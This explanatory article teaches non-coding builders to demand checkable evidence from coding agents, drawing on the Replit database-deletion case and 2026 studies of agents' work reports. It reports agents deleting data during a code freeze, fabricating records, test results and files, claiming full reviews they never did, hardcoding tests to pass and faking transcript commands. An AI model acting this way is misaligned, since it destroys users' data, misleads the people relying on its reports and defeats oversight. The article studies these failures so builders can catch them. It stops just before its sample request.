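# Asking a coding agent for verifiable evidence instead of assurances

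## Coding agents, their reports and builders who do not read code

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and operates tools to build or change software. People who cannot read code now use these agents to build apps by describing what they want, a practice called "vibe coding". The builder is the person who instructs the agent and must decide whether to accept the work. Builders usually learn what an agent did from its report, the agent's own account of what it changed and what now works. Asking for verifiable evidence means asking for something to go with that account, such as a screenshot, a database query or a test run that someone else can repeat.

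### The Replit case of July 2025

Jason Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs in business software. In July 2025 he set out to build an app for SaaStr on Replit, a platform where, according to Platformer, the user types a sentence and an agent designs, writes, tests, publishes and hosts the application. He posted about the project on X, and *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) arranges those posts by date. By July 12 Lemkin, who described himself as a non-coder, was spending about 80% of his time clicking around the app to see what was broken.

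The first problems were with the data. By July 13 the app no longer worked, the same faults kept returning, and Lemkin noticed that the agent had added people to the database who did not exist. Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also lists invented reports and a fake parallel algorithm that made the system look functional. Three days later the agent acknowledged that it had produced test results from hardcoded data, meaning values written into the code beforehand in place of the data the test needed. On July 17 Lemkin complained of "fake data, fake reports" and of lies about a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent had also produced a performance report that falsely stated that almost all systems were working.

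Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, quotes Lemkin's explanation of how he discovered that the agent had falsely claimed the unit tests passed. Batch processing (a job that works through many records at once) failed elsewhere in the app, and he pushed for a reason.

On July 18 Lemkin returned to the project and found that the database with the app's live data was empty. He had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code, and by SaaStr's count had repeated the instruction eleven times in capitals. The agent told him that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data, but the rollback succeeded. "It turns out Replit was wrong", he wrote on July 19, in a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Gil credits Lemkin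 with restoring the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

The deleted records were of 1,206 real executives and at least 1,196 real companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. In a video on LinkedIn, Lemkin made a separate complaint that the agent had filled a database with roughly 4,000 fictional people.

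Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged on X that the agent had deleted data from the production database, called it unacceptable and said that the company had backups. The claims about invented people, false test results and ignored instructions rest on Lemkin's posts and the screenshots he attached. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and suggests that "production" overstated the importance of a quickly made pet project. According to heise, Lemkin himself called it a demo app, although its data were real and he lost about 100 hours of work.

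### Why the confession was not evidence

The agent's messages after the deletion became the most quoted part of the story. Fortune printed one that read, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part". Such an admission is weaker evidence from a language model than from a person, because the model has no job or reputation to lose by making it. Lemkin's question was also leading. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission", and the agent only had to agree. The counts of lost records appear in the same reply, so they too are the agent's own claims. When he asked the agent to score the severity of what it had done, it answered 95 out of 100, a figure not based on any measurement.

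A language model writes by continuing the text in front of it, so earlier messages in a conversation influence later ones. A conversation full of accusations makes an apology likely, whether or not the accusations are right. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, guesses from Lemkin's tone in the thread that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making things up. Models also describe themselves inconsistently. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that identical prompts can produce different answers about what a model can do.

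The agent's explanation also has a gap. In the screenshots that heise describes, the agent wrote that it had run a database command, "npm run db:push", because the database "appeared empty". If the database already looked empty, either something else had emptied it or the agent had misread what it saw. Masad's statement confirms that the agent deleted the data, but not the order of events. Further questioning of the agent could not settle that order, but a stored list of the commands, with their times and results, might.

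The clearest reason for caution is that the agent made a true statement and a false one in the same episode, with equal assurance. It correctly told Lemkin that it had deleted the data, and wrongly told him that nobody could restore them. He learned which statement to believe by looking at the database and running the rollback. He told Fortune that, with hindsight, he would have challenged the agent and found that it was wrong. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to the right internal documents, which is a more ordinary cause than deceit but had the same effect on the builder.

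An agent's confession can be useful as a lead, because it may name a command or a file that somebody can then look up. Statements about motive cannot be checked this way. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose", but no record exists against which to check that claim. The same difficulty arose in April 2026, when the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had deleted his production database in about nine seconds (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat the details with skepticism, since some of them came from the chatbot.

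### What an agent does between the request and the report

Take a small clinic whose manager wants patients to book appointments online. She does not read code. She types a request for a booking page into a chat window, and the agent starts on a cycle:

1. The model reads the request and the existing files, then writes or changes some code.
2. It issues a command, for example to start the app or run a test. The software around the model carries the command out.
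3. That software passes the result back to the model as text, perhaps an error message or a count of tests passed.
4. The model reads the result and either makes another change or stops and writes its report.

The first three steps may repeat dozens of times before the manager hears anything. The results in step 3 come from the computer that ran the commands, but the report in step 4 is new text that the model writes, and nothing in the cycle compares the two. A model can therefore write "all tests pass" after a run in which two failed, or after no run at all. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a transcript of each command and its output, and in a case like Lemkin's, one would check it for the order of events.

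A few other things take shape during the work, and the manager will meet their names in almost any report:

- **Database.** This is the organized store where the app keeps its information. The clinic's would have a table of patients and a table of appointments, with one row for each appointment. A query is a request for particular rows, such as all the appointments on Tuesday.
- **Test.** A test is a short program that exercises another piece of code and compares the outcome with the expected one. It might book the 10:00 slot twice and check that the app refuses the second booking. The agent often writes both the code and the test, and a test with hardcoded results, like the ones Lemkin described, can pass whatever the code does.
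- **Log.** Programs write a running list of what they are doing, usually with the time on each line. The clinic's app might add a line whenever someone makes a booking or an error occurs.
- **Commit.** A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. Replit creates commits automatically at important points in the agent's work, so that the builder can return to an earlier one.
- **Preview and production.** The preview is the private copy of the app that the manager tries out while building. Production is the public copy that patients reach.

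Code and data have separate histories, so returning to last week's commit does not bring back an appointment that someone deleted yesterday. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database as it is by default. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that restoring a database does not change the app's code either. A builder who reads "I have rolled everything back" needs to know whether the agent means the code, the database or both.

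Preview and production can likewise use separate databases or share one. Lemkin's app had a single database for both, so the agent's experiments reached the live records. According to SaaStr's account, its team had never thought that preview and production could share a database. Replit has since separated them. According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can edit the development database, which serves the preview, but cannot modify the production one. Changes to the structure of the tables still carry over when the builder publishes the app. The separation protects the live data, but it also means that a successful test in the preview is weaker evidence about the public app. An agent that saves a test appointment in the preview has shown only that saving works there, because the public copy uses a different database and may have different settings.

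### What the builder can see

A professional programmer who doubts a report can read the changed files. The clinic's manager has the report and the preview, where she can press buttons. The files, transcript, logs and database rows may be a click or two away, but she has no reason to open them unless somebody tells her what to look for, and she wouldn't understand much of what she found.

Clicking around an app is worth doing, and Lemkin spent most of his time that way. But it only tests what the screen displays, and invented records fill a page as well as real ones do. Developers have good reasons to use this mock data in place of real data or a real service while an app is unfinished. It becomes a problem when the agent's report doesn't mention it, because the app then looks further along than it is.

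The Replit case led to technical fixes, such as separate databases and better rollback, and to advice for builders. One of Lemkin's lessons, quoted by TechTarget, was "Accept your new role as QA engineer". QA, or quality assurance, is the job of finding faults before customers do. SaaStr recommended that companies independently verify what agents tell them about critical systems. Replit's documentation now describes a check that needs no code, in which the builder creates something in the published app, such as an order, and then looks for it in the production database. By 2026 researchers were measuring how often agents' reports are false, Anthropic was advising users of its coding agent to ask for evidence, and some products recorded screenshots or videos of the finished work.

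### Three claims about a booking app

Suppose the clinic's agent has finished a booking system that lets patients choose a doctor and a time, enter their name and email address, and log in later to see their appointments. The agent reports that the system is complete, that bookings are saved, that confirmation emails are sent and that patients cannot see each other's records. "Complete" is too vague to check, but the rest of the report contains three claims. A claim is a single checkable statement in a report. Each one needs its own artifact, meaning anything offered to support it.

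**Bookings are saved.** After a patient presses the button, the page can show a thank-you message even if no new row was added to the appointments table. The clinic needs the receptionist to be able to find the appointment in production the next morning, with the right doctor and time.

**Confirmation emails are sent.** An app like this normally hands its emails to an outside mail service. "Sent" could mean that the code tried to hand over the email, that the mail service accepted it, or that it reached the patient's inbox. It could also mean that a mock service, added during development, accepted the email and delivered nothing.

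**Patients cannot see each other's records.** To test this claim, someone has to log in as one patient and try to open another's records. A patient who logs in and sees only her own appointments has not confirmed it, because her page would look the same even if changing a number in the web address opened anyone's record. Of the three claims, this is the easiest to believe from a tidy screen and probably the most damaging for a clinic to get wrong.

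## How often agents' reports are wrong, and in what ways

In 2026 several research groups compared coding agents' reports with the transcripts behind them. They found that false claims are common and that most of them make the work sound more finished than it is. Their figures can't be used as the odds that the clinic manager's report is false, because most of the people studied were software developers and most of the test tasks were deliberately demanding.

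### False claims in developers' sessions

Some developers publish their conversations with coding agents alongside their code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 of these sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model picked out and sorted the episodes, and people checked samples of its work. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by announcing success too early. The only more common complaints were that the agent had broken an explicit instruction or misunderstood the request. The complaints also overlap. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent claimed to have met a condition the developer had set, despite visible evidence that it had not.

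The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports. False claims that nobody noticed led to no complaint, so they weren't counted. Someone who doesn't read code will probably notice fewer false claims than a developer would, so fewer could be counted in their sessions even if the agent made just as many.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per developer message fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Part of that growth may come from a shift toward command-line agents, whose sessions cluster late in the period. Misreporting accounts for 26.66% of complaints about these agents, compared with 20.36% of complaints about agents inside a code editor. Within each group, the rise in misreporting's share was small enough that it could be due to chance.

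Agents rarely correct problems unprompted. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it did so on its own.

Researchers have to sample reports and check each one to learn how often they are wrong, including when nobody complains. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to share them. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's records up to that point, and another verified the judgments. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records supported. A missing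 test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. A builder who catches one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

The true share in this sample may be higher, because some claims could not be settled from the surviving records, and the reports containing them still counted toward the total. But the count also includes small slips, such as a wrong number, that might not change anyone's decision to accept the work. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for coding agents in general. Their developers were early adopters working on public projects. A booking page is simpler than many of those projects, but the clinic's manager is less likely than those developers to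 write a precise request, and nobody knows the net effect of these two differences.

### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

To study what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. An admission is weak evidence by itself, as the Replit agent's confession showed, so they also checked each claim against the records. They set aside 56 of the 395 claims because the records were inconclusive. The other 339 fell into four categories, with a few claims in more than one.

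| Category | Share of 339 claims | How it might look in the clinic's app |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Patients can cancel online", when the button works for only one of the doctors |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "I imported 14 patients", when the table has ten new rows |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | "The mail service is causing the delay", when the agent has not examined the mail service |
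| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "The patients' page now shows the new hours", when the agent changed the receptionist's page |

**Overstated task success.** In one case, a developer's app kept producing errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables when the app started, and reported that this ensured they would exist. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors, and challenged the claim. The agent then rechecked its code and found that it discarded every database command it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, but the change did not do what the report claimed. The developer needed no knowledge of code to discover this, only to restart the server.

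Other agents finished only part of the job. One developer wanted a dropdown list in place of a text box. The agent changed a form, built the app successfully and reported, "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. Another agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested only 100. In the clinic, a fault like this could cut off a long list of appointments while the first page looked normal.

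**Misreported observations.** An agent created four new to-do files, then reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The folder held 10. The user noticed only because the jump looked too large, and asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?" Numbers in a report are worth checking because the user can often count the items themselves.

**Misattributed evidence** is real work that the agent credits to the wrong part or version of the software. One user wanted a card in an app to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a list on the settings page instead, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. In other cases the agent confused two saved versions of the software, so a working public app appeared to contain a fix that had not reached it.

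**Faulty technical explanations.** One agent, trying to find out why an app played no sound, declared that the cause was a particular audio component that carried no data, although none of its observations had isolated that component. A builder who does not read code is unlikely to be able to judge this explanation, but she can check whether the app plays sound after the repair, which is what she needs to know.

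The 69.3% figure depends on which unfaithful claims users notice. A feature that fails right after the agent says "done" is easier to catch than a mistaken explanation, so overstated success may make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

### The cost of putting a false report right

After a challenge, users sent an average of 4.29 further messages before the matter was closed, and the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running commands. A few long cases raise these averages. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, while a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they don't include the time people spent reading, trying the app and typing.

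In the to-do case, an apology was not enough because the wrong total was also in a file that recorded the project's status. The agent had to correct that file and deliver the change. Agents often read such files when they resume work in a new session with no memory of the earlier one, so a false claim left in the file can become the starting point for later work.

Users were also less happy in these cases: Yang and colleagues labeled 40.28% of the messages as dissatisfied, against 17.90% of messages from other sessions. False reports don't explain the whole difference, because broken software annoys people however honestly the agent describes it. The researchers also built a program that looks for unfaithful claims by comparing reports with transcripts.

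### Claims to have reviewed everything

Before the clinic opens its app to patients, the manager might ask the agent to check every file for problems. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on requests like this. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Each model could take in all the files at once, and nothing was broken or missing. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

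The researchers ran each model 20 times on each task. One model refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. They used the transcripts to see which files the agent had opened, and set a generous standard that counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of the runs.

In 80.4% of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed that the agent had read everything or didn't mention the unread files. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each task to see whether the unread files mattered.

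| What happened in the run | Number of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It missed files but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate seen in runs that covered every file. For the clinic, the missed defect could be the one that lets patients open each other's records. Even in the runs that covered every file, agents failed to report about a third of the defects, and in 17.8% of those runs the agent had read less than half of the lines.

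The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, partly because many of their runs came from a task about mathematical proofs, where defects were especially hard to spot. Still, a builder should not take a candid report as a sign of thorough work, only as a useful warning that the review is unfinished.

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%. Models also differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in 65.9% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Such an omission is harder for a builder to catch than a false statement, because the report contains no claim to check.

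These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files, with the evidence for each defect spread out, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse. A request to "check the whole app before we launch" is much closer to what they tested than a request to change the clinic's opening hours, which gives an agent far less to skip. In a further experiment, making agents hand parts of the review to other agents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading.

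### Invented files

An agent can also give the builder a fabricated artifact, which is one that shows something that did not happen. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that agents produced these without any encouragement to deceive. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. In some tasks, the agent had to find a document online, download it and do further work with it, but it had no download tool.

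On average, agents wrote the document themselves and passed it off as the download in 22.27% of these cases. When the document did not exist online, the figure rose to 45.00%. The made-up files included medical records and policy reports, saved under the filenames the user had asked for. The researchers were lenient here too, counting a case as honest if the reply or the file gave any hint that the content was made up.

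Suppose the clinic's manager asks for an insurer's current price list and a neat spreadsheet appears in the project folder. She would have to compare a few of the prices with the insurer's website, because she couldn't tell where they came from just by opening the file.

Agents also swapped sources without saying so. In another set of tasks, they could not open the file the user had named, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. In 53.64% of these cases, on average, the agent answered from the other file and mentioned neither the failure nor the switch.

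This study tested models that newer ones have long since replaced, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so its rates should not be taken to describe today's agents. GPT-5 already did much better than the rest when the document did not exist. It still wrote its own files, but it consistently labeled them as synthetic.

Guo and colleagues then added explicit instructions not to guess or simulate results and to report any problem promptly. The share of tasks in which the agent hid the problem fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for one model, from 77.5% to 30.0% for another and from 83.3% to 50.0% for the third. The researchers describe these reductions as limited, but they are substantial, and such instructions are worth including even though the agents still hid many failures. The researchers tested the instructions only on tasks about reading a file, so the effect on invented downloads is unknown.

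The required answer format also affected how often the models hid failures. Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement, the same three models hid fewer failures, and one model's rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. Asking an agent for a plain "yes" or "no" may make it harder for the agent to say that it could not find out.

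### Admissions of failure hold up better

When an agent says that it has not finished, it is probably right. The best evidence comes from *AgentSWE*, in which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 assignments to build or improve other AI agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For two groups of assignments, they compared the coding agents' final reports with the transcripts, the files and the feedback the agents had received along the way.

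Of 61 final reports, 40 said the work was complete and 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion. If those nine were randomly distributed among the 61, the chance of this would be less than 2%. The sample is small, and a report that claims less is also harder to contradict. Still, the result suggests that the clinic's manager should spend her limited time checking claims that something works, and can usually accept a statement that something doesn't.

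Some of the nine contradictions were blatant. One agent received feedback that its web-research program had scored 5 out of 100 on both example cases and had no matching citations. One round later, it called the program complete and validated, and said every citation resolved. Another agent reported that its final program produced the required output on both examples, although it had never run the final version of the file.

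The work described in the other 31 completion reports could still fail on new cases, because Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if the existing records contradicted it. In eleven attempts to build something from scratch, the coding agents' programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples the agents could see, but averaged 9.9 on cases they had not seen. One program contained code written specifically for its two examples. An agent can truthfully report that both examples pass in such a case, but a person who accepts the program on that basis gets one that does almost nothing else.

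In 13 of 33 cases where a coding agent had added features to an existing product, the finished software itself reported outcomes that its logs or stored data contradicted. The equivalent in the clinic's app is the thank-you page that appears when no appointment has been saved.

### What AI companies report

AI companies publish a document called a system card with many new models, and some of these cards now include measurements of this problem. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

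That is a large improvement, but it does not carry over to every kind of work. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of 100 runs, and 40 of those 53 reports were misleading. A low rate on summarizing code is weak evidence of a low rate on reviewing a large folder of files. Progress is also uneven between versions. Anthropic described the later Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than its other recent models, though this referred to cases where the model was instructed to assert things it knew to be false.

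### Why agents overclaim

Several of these researchers suspect that the way models are trained leads to inaccurate reports. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt tasks. A person, a program or another model scores the results, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the scorer sees mainly the final answer, a confident summary of unfinished work can score as high as finished work. For example, a model can claim in one sentence to have read 200 files, when reading them would take many steps.

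Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Scorers may have rewarded false claims because they could not tell them from true ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always finished them and never had to learn the difference between finishing a job and saying it had. Tang and colleagues note that it is easier to score whether code passes its tests than whether a report is honest.

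Some direct evidence supports this account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on scorers that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Either the remedy was too narrow or the misleading reports also have another cause.

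The most obvious explanation for a wrong report is ordinary error. The agent that counted 14 to-do items instead of ten had nothing to gain from the mistake. The agent in the missing-tables case found the flaw only after the user challenged it, so it seems more likely to have relied on an untested assumption than to have known about the failure. Guo and colleagues add that when a tool fails, the model often receives only a short error message among many other lines of text. It may treat the failure as minor and carry on.

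Several observations help to tell the two explanations apart:

- **Direction.** Careless mistakes should sometimes make the work sound worse than it is. The false reports in AgentSWE all went the other way.
- **What the agent had already seen.** In one of the tasks that Guo and colleagues set, the agent looked for the dose of a drug and its log recorded "Dose found: None". It then gave a specific dose anyway. A model can lose track of something it has read, but this is hard to explain as a simple failure to notice.
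- **Extra effort.** Writing a false document and saving it under the requested name takes several deliberate steps. A miscount takes none.
- **Response to instructions.** Hidden failures became much rarer when the user asked the agent to report problems, so the agents were often able to report them. The instruction may also have made them look more carefully, which would fit either explanation.
- **Ability.** If error were the main cause, stronger models should mislead less. Smyth and colleagues found no such effect within the Claude or GPT families once a review was incomplete.

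These points suggest that training is the main cause of overclaiming and that ordinary error accounts for many of the smaller slips, but they don't prove it. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would train the same model twice, once with scorers who see only the final report and once with scorers who also check the transcript.

Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive, but they differ in how much it helps to ask the agent to check again. An agent usually corrects a miscount when it recounts, as it did with the to-do items. But a trained habit of claiming success can affect the second answer as easily as the first, so asking "Are you sure?" is a poor test of whether the clinic's bookings are saved.

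## Deciding what would count as evidence and asking for it

Since "Are you sure?" settles little, the clinic's manager needs an artifact to set beside each claim, and a way to judge whether the artifact supports it. Three questions do most of this work, and none of them requires reading code:

1. Who made it, and could the agent have altered it?
2. Does it concern the version, data and place that the claim is about?
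3. Would it look the same if the claim were false?

Each question exposes a different fault. Suppose the agent claims that the public app saves patients' bookings.

| Question | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | Fabrication | The agent types out a database row that the database never returned |
| Does it concern the right version, data and place? | Evidence from the wrong state | The row is real, but it comes from the preview's database |
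| Would it look the same if the claim were false? | Selection | A screenshot shows the thank-you page, which appears whether or not the app saved anything |

### Who made it, and could the agent have altered it?

A model can make up a convincing test result as easily as it writes any other text, so an artifact that appears only in the agent's report is weak evidence. Output directly from the software that ran the command is better, although the agent chose the command and may have written the program it runs. The best source is an independent record, kept by a system the agent cannot edit. The manager already has one in her email inbox, provided the agent has no access to it.

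The software that runs the agent normally writes the transcript, which makes it hard for the agent to fake. Smyth and colleagues cite an extreme exception, documented by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked commands. Those agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would fake commands while building a booking app.

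A quick test of a piece of evidence is whether the manager could get it without the agent's help. If she can open the mail service's delivery list from her own login, she doesn't have to wonder whether the agent made it up.

### Does it concern the version, data and place that the claim is about?

Evidence can be real but apply to something other than the work in question. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that prepared a repair and reported that it was "already on that PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes to the main code. This one had been added to the main code more than an hour before the agent wrote the repair, so it could not have included the repair. Another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" after a fix. The health check was real, but it was for an older commit, and the new version had not started. A third agent passed 225 tests and reported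 "Done", but it had uploaded its work to a different copy of the project from the one the developer was waiting on.

The clinic could run into the same fault if the agent tests one commit and then changes the code, tests with mock patients when the claim is about real ones, or tests the preview when the claim is about production. The manager can guard against this by asking for the commit identifier, the time and the web address next to each artifact. She only has to compare the identifier with the one her platform shows for the current version, not understand it.

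The manager should also ask the agent to run the checks after its last change, because a test that passed halfway through may have run on a version that no longer exists. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured how long coding agents kept working after they first reached a correct solution. In its main settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in each solved run came after that point. Agents spent most of those steps on checking and exploring, but some of their later edits broke the solution. In the AgentSWE experiments, Wang and colleagues found that in four of the six contradicted reports about newly built programs, the agent had vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

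### Would it look the same if the claim were false?

A selective artifact is true but chosen or framed so that it suggests more than it shows. One agent in the collection Yang and colleagues studied ran a tool that looks for faults in code and filtered the output to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported, "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and the tool can print the same line when it has found problems.

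Another agent tested a plugin, a small add-on for a larger program, by starting it with a mock version of that program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would now start normally. The user tried it at once, and it froze. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have accurately reported that the plugin started with the mock version, but that nobody had yet checked it in the real program.

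The manager can apply the question by imagining what the agent would have shown her if its claim were false. If the app had failed to save the booking, the thank-you page would probably look the same, but a query on the appointments table would return no new row.

### A worked example

Some hypothetical numbers show how much this difference matters. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the manager thinks there is a 63% chance that a feature works. This happens to be close to the share of reports in which Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim, but a report without false claims doesn't mean that the feature works.

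Of 1,000 hypothetical features like this one, 630 work and 370 are broken. A screenshot of the finished page would appear for 95% of the working features and 60% of the broken ones. A good test would pass for 95% of the working features but only 5% of the broken ones.

| | Screenshot | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Working features that produce it | about 599 of 630 | about 599 of 630 |
| Broken features that produce it | 222 of 370 | about 19 of 370 |
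| Chance that the feature works once she has it | about 73% | about 97% |

The screenshot and the test are equally likely to appear when the feature works, so they differ as evidence only in how often they appear when it is broken.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as one number, how many times more likely the artifact is if the claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 95 divided by 60, or about 1.6, for the screenshot and 95 divided by 5, or 19, for the test. An artifact with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change the manager's mind.

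The ratio multiplies the odds. A 63% chance means odds of 63 to 37, or about 1.7 to 1. Multiplying by 1.6 gives about 2.7 to 1, which is 73%. Multiplying by 19 gives about 32 to 1, which is 97%. The manager will never know the true figures for her own app, but she can usually tell a ratio near 1 from a large one.

A missing artifact is also evidence. If the test fails, the chance that the feature works drops to about 8%. If the agent can't even produce the screenshot, the chance drops to about 18%.

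Collecting more of the same artifact helps less than it seems to. Three screenshots would raise the chance to about 87% if they were independent evidence. But mock data that fills one page convincingly will probably fill the next two, so three screenshots may be worth little more than one.

### When a passing test proves little

The 5% in the example assumes a good test. A test with hardcoded results has a ratio of 1. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced a less obvious case in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites.

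Programs often hold text back and release it in batches. The "flush" instruction is supposed to release it immediately, but in this part of Django it had no effect. One AI model, Devstral, repaired the instruction. Another, Qwen, left it broken and made the program flush automatically whenever it wrote something. Both changes passed the project's own test, which wrote some text, gave the flush instruction, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. Qwen's change passed because its automatic flushes met that condition.

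Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before giving the instruction. Devstral's repair passed this stricter test and Qwen's failed. Qwen's repair also caused errors with some kinds of output that had worked before.

The project's test had failed on the original code, so it could detect a missing repair, but it couldn't distinguish this wrong repair from the right one. A claim can be false in several ways, and an artifact may rule out only some of them. In the clinic's app, for example, a test might sign up a new patient, book an appointment and check that the mail service received an email. That test would pass even if the app sent only a welcome message, so it should count only emails that the app sends after the booking.

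### How to build the request

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, advises users to "have Claude show evidence rather than asserting success". It suggests test output, the command the agent ran and its result, or a screenshot. According to the guide, reviewing evidence takes less time than repeating the check and also works for sessions the user did not watch.

This is good advice, but it lets the agent choose the evidence. A builder who can't read code does better to choose it herself, in three steps.

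It helps to split the request into claims, each small enough that a single result could show it is false. "Patients can manage their appointments" is too large because it covers viewing, changing and canceling, and each of these could work for one doctor and fail for another.

**The manager should name the evidence and the failing result before work starts.** If the agent chooses its evidence at the end, it can pick whatever came out well, and by then she wants the app finished and is inclined to accept it. She should be able to recognize the failing result, such as "the other patient's name appears on the screen". If she can't think of one, she can ask the agent how the feature could look finished and still be broken. Anthropic suggests a similar method for larger features, in which the agent interviews the user and writes a plan that ends with a check of the whole feature. The user then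 opens a new session to carry out the plan.

An agent that knows the check in advance can build something that passes it and does little else, as happened in AgentSWE. The manager should therefore also use a challenge input, a value she chooses only after the work is finished.

**A request for evidence should allow "not checked" as an answer.** If the only options are "passed" and "failed", an agent that couldn't run a check has to give a misleading answer. OverclaimBench showed that a general invitation to describe the scope of a review is not enough. Requiring an answer for every claim should leave less room for omissions, although the researchers did not test this.

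An agent could also mark every item "not checked", which would be honest but useless. The manager should treat each "not checked" as unfinished work and ask what the agent would need in order to check it.

### A sample request

A weak request for the clinic's booking system might read:

> Build online booking for our clinic. When you've finished, tell me: does it work?

The agent will probably say yes. If agents said yes for 95% of working features and 85% of broken ones, which are again invented figures, the answer would raise the manager's 63% to only about 66%. A stronger request takes a few more minutes to write:

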